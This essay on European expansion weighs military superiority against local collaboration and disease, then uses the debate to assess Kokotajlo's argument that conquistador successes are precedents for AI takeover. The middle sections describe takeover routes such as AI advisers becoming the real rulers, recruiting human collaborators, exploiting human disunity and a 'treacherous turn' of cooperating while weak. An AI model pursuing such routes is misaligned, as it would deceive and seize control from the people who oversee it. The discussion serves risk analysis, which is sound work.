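# What European expansion can tell us about AI takeover: military superiority or local collaboration

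## Two explanations of European expansion and the question they raise about AI

European expansion is the process by which western European states, trading companies and settlers gained land and trade on every other inhabited continent between the voyages of the late fifteenth century and the First World War. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reports that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914, counting former colonies and Europe itself (8 percent of the world's land). The 1800 figure is uncertain. Hoffman took it from an older work that cites no source, and when he recalculated it he got between 36 and 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia he counted as actually under their control.

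Even the lowest figure is hard to explain. In 1800 the Industrial Revolution had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe, so steam gunboats and repeating rifles cannot explain what Europeans already held. Europeans had also sent out very few soldiers. Hernán Cortés led about 900 Europeans in the final campaign against Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire in Mexico, which fell in 1521.

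Historians and political scientists disagree about how such small European forces succeeded. The military-superiority explanation is that Europeans won because they had better weapons, tactics and military organisation. The collaboration explanation is that they owed their early gains mostly to local allies, divided opponents and their own deference to states too strong to fight. The dispute is relevant to AI because some writers on AI risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo in 2020, have cited the same conquests as precedents for an AI system taking power from humanity.

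### Military superiority

The historian Michael Roberts wrote of a "military revolution" in Europe between 1560 and 1660, and Geoffrey Parker later extended the idea to the rise of the West between 1500 and 1800. Kinkel (2019) summarizes the argument in a review of a book by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who attacks it. In this account, guns and new kinds of fortress spread through Europe from about 1450. Rulers then needed larger and better-trained armies, as well as officials to run them and taxes to pay for them. This arms race left European rulers with stronger states and better weapons, and both gave them an advantage over the rest of the world.

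Parker, in *The Cambridge History of Warfare*, names five foundations of the Western way of war: technology, discipline, an aggressive military tradition, eclecticism and finance. He writes that Western armies usually relied on superior technology to make up for inferior numbers. He does not claim that they had better technology everywhere, least of all before musket volleys and field artillery arrived in the early seventeenth century.

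Hoffman, an economic historian, accepts that Europeans had a military edge and asks how they got it, since the Chinese invented gunpowder and armies across Eurasia used it well. He thinks the usual answer, that European states were constantly at war with one another, is incomplete. Eighteenth-century India also had incessant war, and armies there were quick to adopt new weapons, yet most of the innovations came from the West. Hoffman argues that Europe's rulers were in what economists call a tournament, a contest in which rivals make enormous efforts to win a prize. He also made this argument in an earlier article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* The prize was money, territory, glory or the defence of the faith, and political conditions let rulers raise the taxes to pursue it. In the 1780s military spending took over 7 percent of gross domestic product in France and 12 percent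 in Britain, against about 5 percent in the United States at the end of the Cold War. Armies learned from each war, and because gunpowder weapons were still new, they had a great deal left to learn.

Hoffman's term "the gunpowder technology" includes guns, armed ships, fortifications, swords, lances and pikes, as well as the training, supply and administration that made soldiers effective, because he thinks it should cover everything that made victory more likely. This breadth suits a comparison with AI, where a lead might lie in planning or coordination as easily as in weapons. A neutral term for such a lead is *capability gap*, meaning how far one side exceeds the other in the abilities that decide a conflict. But if technology is whatever made victory more likely, the claim that technology won is nearly true by definition. It has some content only because Hoffman treats epidemics, local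 allies and divisions among the conquered as separate factors.

Historians also disagree about how large the gap was. Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, draws on recent Chinese-language research to argue that China's gunpowder technology was as good as or better than Europe's from the 1300s to the late 1600s, apart from a lag between about 1470 and 1520. In his account, China fell badly behind only in the eighteenth century, during a long peace. Chinese artillery helped defeat the Portuguese in 1522, and in 1560 a Chinese general described musketeers firing in turns, about forty years before the technique appeared in the Low Countries. This is strong evidence against a general European lead. But most of it concerns China, where Europeans conquered almost nothing before 1800, so it has little bearing on whether they had a lead over the Aztecs or the Incas.

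### Local collaboration

In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) argues that the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the defining features of the military revolution in Europe. If so, the revolution cannot explain what those expeditions achieved. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to Europeans' ability to win local support and allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful non-Western states.

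His 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, makes the case at length. Kinkel reports that many colonies began as private ventures funded by shareholders, and that no overseas empire of the period relied on the large professional armies that fought in Europe. European states did send such armies against the Ottoman Empire in North Africa and eastern Europe, but lost more often than they won. Peter Gordon, reviewing the book for the *Asian Review of Books*, cites Mombasa, where in 1698 Omani forces captured a Portuguese stronghold that had European-style fortifications. These defeats are good evidence that the armies and fortifications of the military revolution did not guarantee victory, but they do not show whether a few hundred men with steel swords and horses had an advantage over opponents who had neither.

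An earlier critic, William R. Thompson, challenged this view in "The Military Superiority Thesis and the Ascendancy of Western Eurasia in the World System" (*Journal of World History*, 1999). The thesis, as he defined it, is that Europeans were able to subordinate the rest of the world between 1500 and 1900 because they had better military technology, which came from intensive warfare within Europe and a series of military revolutions. Thompson examined five cases, ranging from Mexico and Peru to southeast Asia, and concluded that the thesis gives technology too much weight. He thought three other factors were at least as important: how vulnerable each target was, whether the Europeans needed allies and could find them, and a world economy that increasingly favoured Europe.

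Thompson's position is milder than Sharman's, though. In his cases, no factor worked entirely independently of the others. He also thought military superiority mattered, especially at sea, and it may have mattered most in helping Portuguese, Dutch and English forces reach the coasts of Africa and Asia and survive there.

The collaboration explanation combines claims about local allies, disunity and deference, and one can be true without the others. A *local ally* is a people, ruler or faction in the invaded region that fought for, supplied or guided the Europeans. About 75,000 Native Americans were on the Spanish side in the last campaign against Tenochtitlan. *Disunity* is the failure of threatened parties to resist together. It can help even an invader with no allies, because each neighbour that stays out of the fighting leaves the invader with one fewer enemy. *Deference* means accepting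 a subordinate position under a stronger power in return for safety, trade or a foothold, as European merchants did in Mughal India and China. Deference can explain how Europeans came to hold trading posts on foreign coasts, but it cannot by itself explain the fall of an empire, so Sharman's emphasis on it fits Asia much better than Mexico.

Hoffman grants that allies and internal divisions were crucial, but argues that the allies were backing a likely winner. In his account, they could take Tenochtitlan only with Cortés, whose weapons and horsemen could open a breach in the Aztec lines that the allies could then exploit with their numbers. If Hoffman is right, counting allies will not settle the argument, because the alliance was partly an effect of the capability gap. Defenders of Sharman's view need some reason to think that the allies would have joined a newcomer who lacked that advantage.

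### Dates and disease

Sharman and Hoffman disagree partly because they cover different periods. Sharman's claim covers roughly 1500 to 1800 (Hare, in another review of the book, gives the late fifteenth through the late eighteenth century), while Hoffman's account runs to 1914. Sharman accepts that Europeans had a real lead after industrialisation, and Kinkel, in her own words, calls the story of guns and empire true for the years from 1800 to 1950. Sharman rejects treating Cortés, Vasco da Gama, the British victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757 and the colonial wars of the nineteenth century as four centuries of Western dominance.

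By Hoffman's figures, Europeans had gained territory outside Europe equal to about 27 percent of the world's land by 1800, and they gained another 49 percent by 1914. Most of this expansion therefore came after 1800, when both camps accept that Europeans led in technology. That agreement does not settle whether the lead would have been enough without local help.

Disease makes the earlier period harder to explain. Smallpox, measles and other crowd diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, Australia and the Pacific Islands, while Europeans, who had long lived with these diseases, were resistant. Smallpox seems to have struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before the city fell, and it killed the Aztec king.

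Hoffman denies that Europeans' resistance to disease was the main cause of their conquests. Invaders from China or the Middle East would have had the same resistance, and it gave the Portuguese no edge in South Asia, where people were immune too. In Mexico, smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out against a three-month siege. Hoffman also cites demographic research which suggests that native populations would have recovered from the epidemics if the conquest had not driven people from their homes and into forced labour.

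Andrade thinks that Hoffman plays down disease too much. The vast majority of the 35 percent lay in the Americas, and the only other significant areas that Europeans had colonised and held by 1800 were Siberia and parts of South and Southeast Asia. This geographical objection is strong. Hoffman shows that disease was not enough to bring down an empire, but he does not show that Europeans could have succeeded without it. Epidemics helped them take most of the land they gained before 1800, so neither arms alone nor allies alone can explain those gains.

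### The question about AI

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans can no longer reverse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough to dominate the world. A capability gap can be much smaller than that. Cortés's men had better weapons than the Aztecs, but the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan before the Spanish returned and took the city.

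Each explanation of the conquests, if it were right, would support a different expectation about AI:

- If a capability gap was enough for conquest, a more capable AI system might win alone, whether or not any human agreed to help it.
- If conquest required allies and disunity, an AI takeover would depend on human help and human division. The system would need human collaborators, meaning people or organisations that help it gain power, knowingly or not, and it would need other humans to fail to resist together.

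The words "enough" and "required" describe two relations that are easy to confuse. A condition is *sufficient* for a result if the result follows whenever the condition holds, and *necessary* if the result never happens without it. For example, an airline requires both a ticket and a passport to board an international flight, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If the staff turn away a traveller who has a ticket but no passport, this shows that a ticket is not sufficient, but it gives no reason to think that people can fly without a ticket.

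The same mistake is easy to make about the conquests. Hoffman himself mentions the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, which the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer. Such failures show that European arms were not sufficient everywhere, but not that they were unnecessary in Mexico. To show that, a critic would have to find a case where Europeans brought down a comparable empire without any military edge.

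A single conquest without local help would show that allies were not necessary. The obvious candidate is Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, with 167 men and, on Hoffman's account, no native allies. But capturing the emperor falls short of conquering the empire, and Hoffman notes that the Spaniards did have native help when they held Cuzco against an Inca siege that began in 1536.

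The airport comparison is imperfect because a traveller either has a ticket or does not, whereas capability gaps vary in size. A side that needs allies to win at one gap might win alone if the gap were several times wider. The conquests could therefore show at most that allies were necessary at the size of gap the Europeans had. Perhaps neither expectation is quite right, since Thompson and Hoffman both describe causes that worked through one another. Applied to AI, Hoffman's reading of Tenochtitlan would mean that a system still needed human help, and that people gave it because the system looked likely to win.

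## The argument from the conquistadors to AI takeover

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used sixteenth-century history to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The essay appeared on the website of AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project. In comments on it, he attributed the opposing view to two AI researchers, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarised it, any entity that takes over the world needs more power than the rest of the world put together, so it must either start out very powerful, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI project could grow that fast if AI began improving itself explosively in one place, but people who hold this view expect such an explosion to happen in many places at once.

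Kokotajlo later called this way of thinking "the China argument". The reasoning is that China is far more capable than any single human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI system would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human to do so. How capable an AI system would have to be affects estimates of risk. Kokotajlo pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave only a 40 percent chance of takeover even assuming that a misaligned AI system had escaped, was seeking power and had caused at least a trillion dollars in damage. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors, the Iberian commanders who seized territory overseas in the early sixteenth century, are counterexamples to the China argument.

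### Three conquerors and two causes

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. Kokotajlo puts the number of local allies who fought on his side in the final assault at 80,000 to 200,000, while Hoffman puts it at 75,000. Pizarro's small force reached Inca territory during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush, gave the Incas orders through him for months, then killed him and governed through puppet rulers. The Spanish did not have complete control until 1572.

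Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had carried out the plan. Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires. He had no help from plague or civil war, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

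Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains these successes. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Albuquerque's lead in ships, armour and cannons was smaller still.

Kokotajlo asks the reader to suppose that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. If he is right, the equipment was not sufficient. But the thought experiment does not show what was missing, because the warriors would have lacked several things that the Spaniards had, such as resistance to smallpox and the ability to claim that they spoke for a powerful king overseas. Kokotajlo says that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and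 Pizarro a hearing. Cortés's claim was partly a bluff, since the next Spanish force to arrive had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not an expert, guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill. The conquistadors knew when they could get away with breaking a promise and how to persuade local groups to join them. Local rulers often misjudged them, as Atahualpa did when he let Pizarro come close enough to kidnap him. Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience, because it would be odd for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands. The Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts.

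This part of the explanation is weaker than the part about technology, because Kokotajlo infers the skill largely from the successes it is supposed to explain. A case in which the invaders had better technology but no advantage in experience would be a better test, and he later suggested one. When an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in the 1850s to force Japan to open its ports, he thinks the technological gap was at least as large as in Mexico. But the Dutch had warned the Japanese government that Perry was coming, and Japan's actual ruler stayed well away from him. Japan modernised without falling under foreign rule. Kokotajlo gives this case little weight, since Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

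Kokotajlo relies on both explanations. Technology fits the military-superiority explanation, but diplomatic skill fits largely under collaboration, because it mostly won the conquistadors local allies, and Kokotajlo says local allies were crucial to Albuquerque too. Someone who agrees with Sharman that Europeans depended on local support can therefore accept much of Kokotajlo's argument.

The source of the alliances remains in dispute. If European skill produced them, a skilful AI system might form its own. But if they came mostly from hatred of Tenochtitlan, Cortés was lucky in where he landed, and an AI system would need similar luck. Kokotajlo expected historians to report that people joined Cortés both because he seemed to represent a powerful distant empire and because they wanted to overthrow the Aztecs.

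### From the conquistadors to AI

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, has only somewhat better technology and diplomacy, knows little about the region and is quarrelling internally. By analogy, he thinks a world takeover by a "small AI", one that starts with few resources, is less implausible in mildly favourable circumstances than people sometimes assume. He says the cases prove nothing about AI, but he finds them suggestive.

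He imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who do not. This would not require new physical technology. Better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, attacking computer networks and persuading people might be enough. The AI system would not need unlimited powers of persuasion, since the conquistadors did not have them either.

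Kokotajlo went further in his comments, writing that he was by then fairly convinced that an AI system could take over even if it surpassed the most brilliant humans by only as much as they surpass average people. He also called the conquests precedents for a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system cooperates while weak and acts against humans once it expects to succeed. Pizarro, for example, got near Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace.

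The argument from the conquistadors to a small AI depends on the conquistadors' lead being modest, and not everyone agrees that it was. One reader quoted a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. The historian thinks horses, steel or disciplined infantry would each have given almost any of those societies an advantage, probably an overwhelming one. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards, if it could have got there.

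Kokotajlo replied that he saw no strong conflict with the historian, since he agreed technology was the main factor. But they disagree about how large the gap was. If the historian is right, Mexico and Peru show what a small force can do with a large military lead, and Kokotajlo's only evidence of what it can do with a modest lead is the ports Albuquerque captured.

### Predictions about Prescott's history

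Kokotajlo had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject when he wrote the essay. After it attracted attention, he began reading William H. Prescott's *The Conquest of Mexico and The Conquest of Peru*, a 1,400-page nineteenth-century work. Early on, he published predictions about what he would find, most with probabilities, so that he wouldn't learn a mass of facts and then decide they supported what he already believed. After finishing the book, he judged each prediction.

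| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic | 80% | Yes, possibly more than 50% |
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies and enemies were within a factor of ten | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gives no numbers |
| Disease helped the Spanish keep control afterwards | 60% | Unclear or no |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics much less well than the Spanish understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
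| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic skill | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Horses came first, then armour, steel weapons and guns |
| Pizarro planned his strategy by learning from Cortés | 90% | Yes, he had even interviewed him |
| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

Handheld guns turned out to matter little, and cannons were useful mostly for knocking down fortifications. Kokotajlo had not thought of ships when he made his list, but after reading Prescott he wondered whether the Spaniards could have won without the small fleet they built on the lake around Tenochtitlan.

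The verdicts are stronger evidence for a gap in experience than for a gap in diplomatic skill. The Aztecs did not know how to use pikes against cavalry, and they learned what cannons could do only by losing battles. The Incas let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and went on obeying Atahualpa after his capture. Kokotajlo thinks they would have avoided these mistakes if they had known what had happened in Mexico. But the prediction that most directly tested his second cause, diplomatic skill, had an unclear result. He found that the Aztecs made mistakes, such as failing to foresee the kidnapping of their emperor, but he could not say how unreasonable those mistakes were at the time. He was also surprised by how well informed the Aztecs were about Cortés from the moment he entered their territory.

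Publishing predictions in advance was a good precaution, and Kokotajlo reported the results that did not favour him. But he judged his own predictions, many of which did not specify precisely what would count as success, and he judged them all against Prescott's account. Dominik Lukes, who writes about historical analogies, objected that Prescott's generation did not reflect on its own point of view and lacked many of the documents that historians have now. The exercise is therefore a good check on whether the essay agrees with the traditional story of the conquests, but not on whether that story is true.

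### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. In his reading of historians, smallpox and other Old World diseases explain the conquests in the Americas, and technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases. By the time Pizarro reached Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and their deaths had set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won.

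Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and argued that it could not have changed the odds enough to matter. Suppose a small force conquers a region with 10,000 times its strength. If disease had already destroyed 90 percent of the region's strength, the region would still have been 1,000 times stronger than the invaders, and their victory would still be surprising.

Barnett argued that a state that loses 90 percent of its people loses more than 90 percent of its power. Its chain of command has probably collapsed too, and many of the survivors are ill or disabled. People with no theory of germs may blame one another for the catastrophe, which makes it harder to act together. Barnett thought that such a state has more or less stopped existing. Another reader summarized his view as a loss of 99.9 percent or more of the state's power, and Barnett said this was fair. With a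 loss that large, the invaders face odds of at most 10 to 1 rather than 1,000 to 1, and horses and steel might be enough to explain their victory.

They also disagreed about how many people had died by the time of the conquests. Barnett put the losses at 60 to 90 percent for the Incas and 40 percent for the Aztecs, and added that the death rate understates the damage. Kokotajlo recalled a figure of about 50 percent. He compared this with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans, and predicted, though he had not checked, that it had not let small bands of outsiders take over European governments.

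Kokotajlo's best evidence is that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and allied with Tlaxcala, a city hostile to them. The epidemic therefore cannot explain why the emperor let Cortés in or why the Tlaxcalans joined him. But the timing also supports Barnett, because the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan before the epidemic and lost the city after it. Albuquerque's case cannot settle the matter, because he took ports rather than an empire. In Kokotajlo's other two cases, the conquered empire had just suffered an epidemic.

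Kokotajlo mentioned a better candidate in the same exchange, the British victory at Plassey, where the East India Company's army was heavily outnumbered and disease gave it no comparable help. Barnett objected that Europeans had a large technological lead by then. Kokotajlo guessed that the lead at Plassey was smaller than Cortés's. Either way, the Company had also persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides, so the case is at least as much about collaboration as about arms.

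Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay saying that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Barnett thought it far from obvious that advanced AI would arrive in a world already in disarray, as the caveat would require. He also argued that if disease destroyed the American empires, the lesson is that AI systems might create pandemics, which is a different danger from the one Kokotajlo described. Kokotajlo replied that the conquistadors needed only local factions willing to help an outsider overthrow those in power, and that ordinary civil wars and rebellions produce such factions all the time. This reply is reasonable about allies but less convincing about the siege of Tenochtitlan, where the Spaniards' opponents had lost a king and a great many soldiers to smallpox within the previous year.

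### Whether these were conquests

Lukes made the more basic objection that a few Europeans did not conquer such large regions. He recommended Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. In his view, people who call Cortés a conqueror are repeating Cortés's own propaganda and reading the empires of the late nineteenth century back into the sixteenth. Cortés and Pizarro used local allies to destroy two recent and very unpopular empires. They then had far less control over the population than Germany had over occupied Poland or France in the Second World War, and most people in these regions came under effective government only much later.

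Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but still called it a conquest. If the Spanish did not conquer the Aztecs, he wrote, then Alexander did not conquer Persia. He thinks the point at which resistance stops being possible matters most for the comparison with AI. If the people of a region have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders after a certain date, the invaders have conquered them by that date, even if the worst consequences come a century later.

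He made a similar point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen years before anyone deploys a superhuman system. He allowed that people might lose this ability gradually rather than on a single day.

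This definition suits AI takeover, which also depends on whether humans can still reverse what has happened. But it does not settle the argument with Lukes, because it leaves open when the Aztecs and Incas lost their chance to reverse the conquest. That moment is hard to date in Peru. Four years after Atahualpa's capture, the puppet ruler Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake Cuzco. If he had a realistic chance of winning, Pizarro's original force had not conquered Peru in 1532 or 1533, and much of the credit belongs to the Spaniards and local allies who joined the war later. Kokotajlo admitted another possibility, that the Spanish stayed because too few people wanted them gone badly enough. If so, their survival is little evidence of how firmly they controlled Peru.

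### What three successes can show

Kokotajlo rejected the charge that he had picked his cases to suit his argument. Three commanders from the same small part of Europe attacked three separate powers within a few decades, and all three succeeded. Dozens of others from the same region followed with smaller successes. On the morning he began the essay, Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque. Cortés and Pizarro led him to predict that there would be similar stories from the same period, and he found Albuquerque by looking for them.

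This is a good reply to the suggestion that the victories were pure luck or individual genius. But he was bound to find another success, because he was not looking for commanders who had failed. The three cases are also not fully independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. The number of expeditions Spain and Portugal sent out in this period could also explain the clustering, since enough attempts will produce several spectacular victories even if most fail.

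The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo suggested when he wrote that their record was not one of a few successes among many failures. A list of famous conquerors leaves out the people who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, took several hundred men to Florida in 1528, and all but a handful died. Lukes noted that the Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who were already more fragmented than the Aztecs, and that the Portuguese achieved almost nothing in China for centuries. Serge Gruzinski's *The Eagle and the Dragon* compares Cortés's actions in Mexico with proposals to invade China that Portuguese captives in Canton made in 1522 and 1523. The captives had similar ambitions to Cortés, who had taken Tenochtitlan only a year or two earlier, but nothing came of their proposals.

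The three cases can show that such an outcome is possible, though one clear case would be enough for that. Barnett agreed that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes taken over large areas, but he denied that such advantages are often sufficient by themselves. Three successes cannot show that they are, because the success rate depends on how many serious attempts there were, and nobody in this exchange tried to list them. The rate would be 60 percent if there were five attempts and 3 percent if there were a hundred.

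The conquest of Mexico shows that a conqueror need not start out stronger than its opponents, but it does not show that the winning side can be weaker at the end. Cortés won at the head of a mostly Native American army that, by Kokotajlo's figures, was of roughly the same order of size as the Aztec one. A defender of the view Kokotajlo attacks could therefore say that the stronger side won. Kokotajlo, who later described conquest as the growth of a coalition, would reply that Cortés did not bring that strength with him. Mexico was also only one region, whereas an AI takeover would have to overcome or win over the whole world.

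A low success rate would not be very reassuring if AI systems made many attempts, because a takeover has to succeed only once. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, would have about a 46 percent chance of producing at least one success. But the attempts would probably not be independent. The Incas made their worst mistakes because no one had told them about the Spanish conquest of Mexico, whereas people who had survived one attempted AI takeover would know something about how the next might begin.

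## Could superior capability win alone?

A large enough capability gap might make allies unnecessary, and military analysts can estimate how large it would have to be with a simple set of equations. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote them during the First World War to describe how two forces wear each other down. He had aircraft and warships in mind, but the equations also show what a few hundred men would need to beat an empire's army on their own.

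### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that A fighters on one side meet B fighters on the other. Each fighter on side A puts α enemies out of action per hour, and each fighter on side B puts out β. If everyone can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB  and  dB/dt = −αA

In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) divides one equation by the other to remove time, which gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides shows that αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, side A can never fall to zero, so A wins. This is Lanchester's *square law*. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its people to each enemy shot. In MacKay's example, an army twice as large as its opponent wins even though the opponent's soldiers are three times as effective, because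 two squared is four, which is more than three.

In hand-to-hand fighting, by contrast, only a few people can reach one opponent at a time. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, describe the extreme case, in which the two sides fight a series of one-on-one duels. Extra fighters can only replace the fallen. The result is the *linear law*, under which side A wins if αA > βB. The law also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, since a larger force then offers more targets.

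If a hypothetical 900 attackers faced 100,000 defenders, they would be outnumbered about 111 to 1. To win under the linear law, each attacker would have to be more than 111 times as effective as each defender. Under the square law, the required ratio is the square of that, about 12,300. The linear law fits Mexico and Peru better because much of the fighting there was hand to hand, though Aztec archers and Inca slingers could concentrate on the same targets to some extent.

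Even with firearms, a small force may not need to be 12,300 times as effective as its enemy. MacKay considers a few technologically superior attackers facing a huge army of defenders. The attackers have targets everywhere, but most defenders cannot find anyone to shoot at, so at first their numbers hardly matter. In his equations, if the 900 attackers are 111 times as effective, about 61,000 defenders remain when half the attackers are gone, and the defenders then win by numbers. If the attackers are 555 times as effective, only about 8,200 defenders remain at that point, and the 450 surviving attackers would win even under the square law.

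A small force also needs less of an advantage if it can fight its enemies one at a time. MacKay shows that if an army splits into equal groups that fight one at a time, its strength under the square law is divided by the number of groups. If the 100,000 defenders fought this way in 100 groups of 1,000, the attackers would need an advantage of only about 123. In this example, the defenders' disunity helps the attackers as much as making their weapons a hundred times better would.

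These thresholds are rough because the laws fit some battles and not others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a study in which the square law fits the 1945 American assault on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the linear law also fits that battle fairly well, with an R² of 0.90, and neither basic law fits Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit with particular battles to chance events.

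MacKay also mentions an analysis of many battles in which the best fit raises numbers to the power of 0.7, rather than 1 or 2. On that fit, the 900 attackers would need only about a 27-fold advantage. Armies rarely fight at odds of 111 to 1, so this is a large extrapolation, but it is a reason not to treat 12,300 as a fact about war. MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. They are more useful for showing which conditions help a small force.

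### What the laws leave out

Atkinson and colleagues point out that the square law assumes that nobody wastes fire on targets already hit, that each side can use its whole force from the start, and that the loser fights to the last soldier. They describe a 1982 battle in Lebanon in which a battalion of 30 Israeli tanks met about six Syrian tanks on a narrow mountain road, where only the tank at the front of the Israeli column could fire. After the Syrians hit three tanks in a row, the Israeli commander retreated with most of his battalion unharmed.

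His decision shows why morale matters. An army that gives up after losing a tenth of its soldiers is much easier to beat than one that fights on, even if the two are equal in numbers and weapons. The basic laws also have no term for surprise or for the capture of a commander.

The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, associates the use of Lanchester's theory with analysts who compare the two sides' weapons. Others look at tactics, skill, morale and leadership. We could count all of these as part of α, much as Hoffman counts training and administration as technology. But then nobody could work out α until the battle was over, and we could only use the equations to restate who won.

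### Cajamarca and Cuzco

Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in the Peruvian highlands, on 16 November 1532 came closest to a victory without allies. Hoffman says Pizarro's 167 men faced an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. The Spaniards had about 60 horses, four cannons and a dozen guns. They killed at least 2,000 people, and no Spaniard died.

The siege of Cuzco, the Inca capital, is a harder test. Manco Inca, the puppet ruler who had turned against the Spaniards, surrounded the city in May 1536. Hoffman puts Manco's army at over 100,000 and the Spaniards inside at 190. The table shows how many times more effective than an attacker each Spaniard would have had to be if the Spaniards had fought alone.

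| Encounter | Spaniards | Opponents | Advantage needed, linear law | Advantage needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 | 5,000–6,000 | 30–36 | 900–1,300 |
| Cuzco, 1536 | 190 | 100,000 | 526 | 277,000 |

An advantage of 30 is not absurd for armoured horsemen against people on foot who had never seen a horse. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantage was his horsemen's swords and lances, along with discipline and experience. Over half the Spaniards had probably fought Native Americans before. But Cajamarca is a poor test of this advantage, because Atahualpa's attendants had come to the meeting unarmed. In Lanchester's terms, their effectiveness β was close to zero, so almost any Spanish effectiveness α would have been enough. Much of the Spaniards' advantage that day came from surprise, which Pizarro could not expect to repeat.

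The enclosed town square also helped him. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023) tested the effect of terrain with simulated battles in a video game and then with real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants when the ground was complex. *Ant warfare*, by Australia's national science agency CSIRO, explains that a large army cannot easily surround its opponents in tunnels, alleyways and difficult terrain. Ants are weak evidence about sixteenth-century Peru, but the same mechanism underlies the linear law.

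The ambush destroyed only the emperor's bodyguard, and the tens of thousands of Inca soldiers camped outside the town did not counterattack. Pizarro then used the captive emperor's authority in place of an army of his own, and collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold. The Spaniards won the ambush without allies, but their gains from it depended on Incas continuing to obey their ruler. By the time Pizarro reached Cuzco in November 1533, peoples who resented Inca rule had joined him.

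By Lanchester's laws, each Spaniard at Cuzco would have had to be worth more than 500 Inca soldiers, even in a series of duels. Swords and horses can't explain so large an advantage. Either the besiegers could not use most of their soldiers at once, or the Spaniards did not fight alone, and both seem to be true. The fighting took place in streets and around a fortress, and native allies helped defend the city. The siege lasted about ten months, during which many of Manco's soldiers went home to tend their fields. The Spaniards were also waiting for reinforcements, which Lanchester's basic equations leave out.

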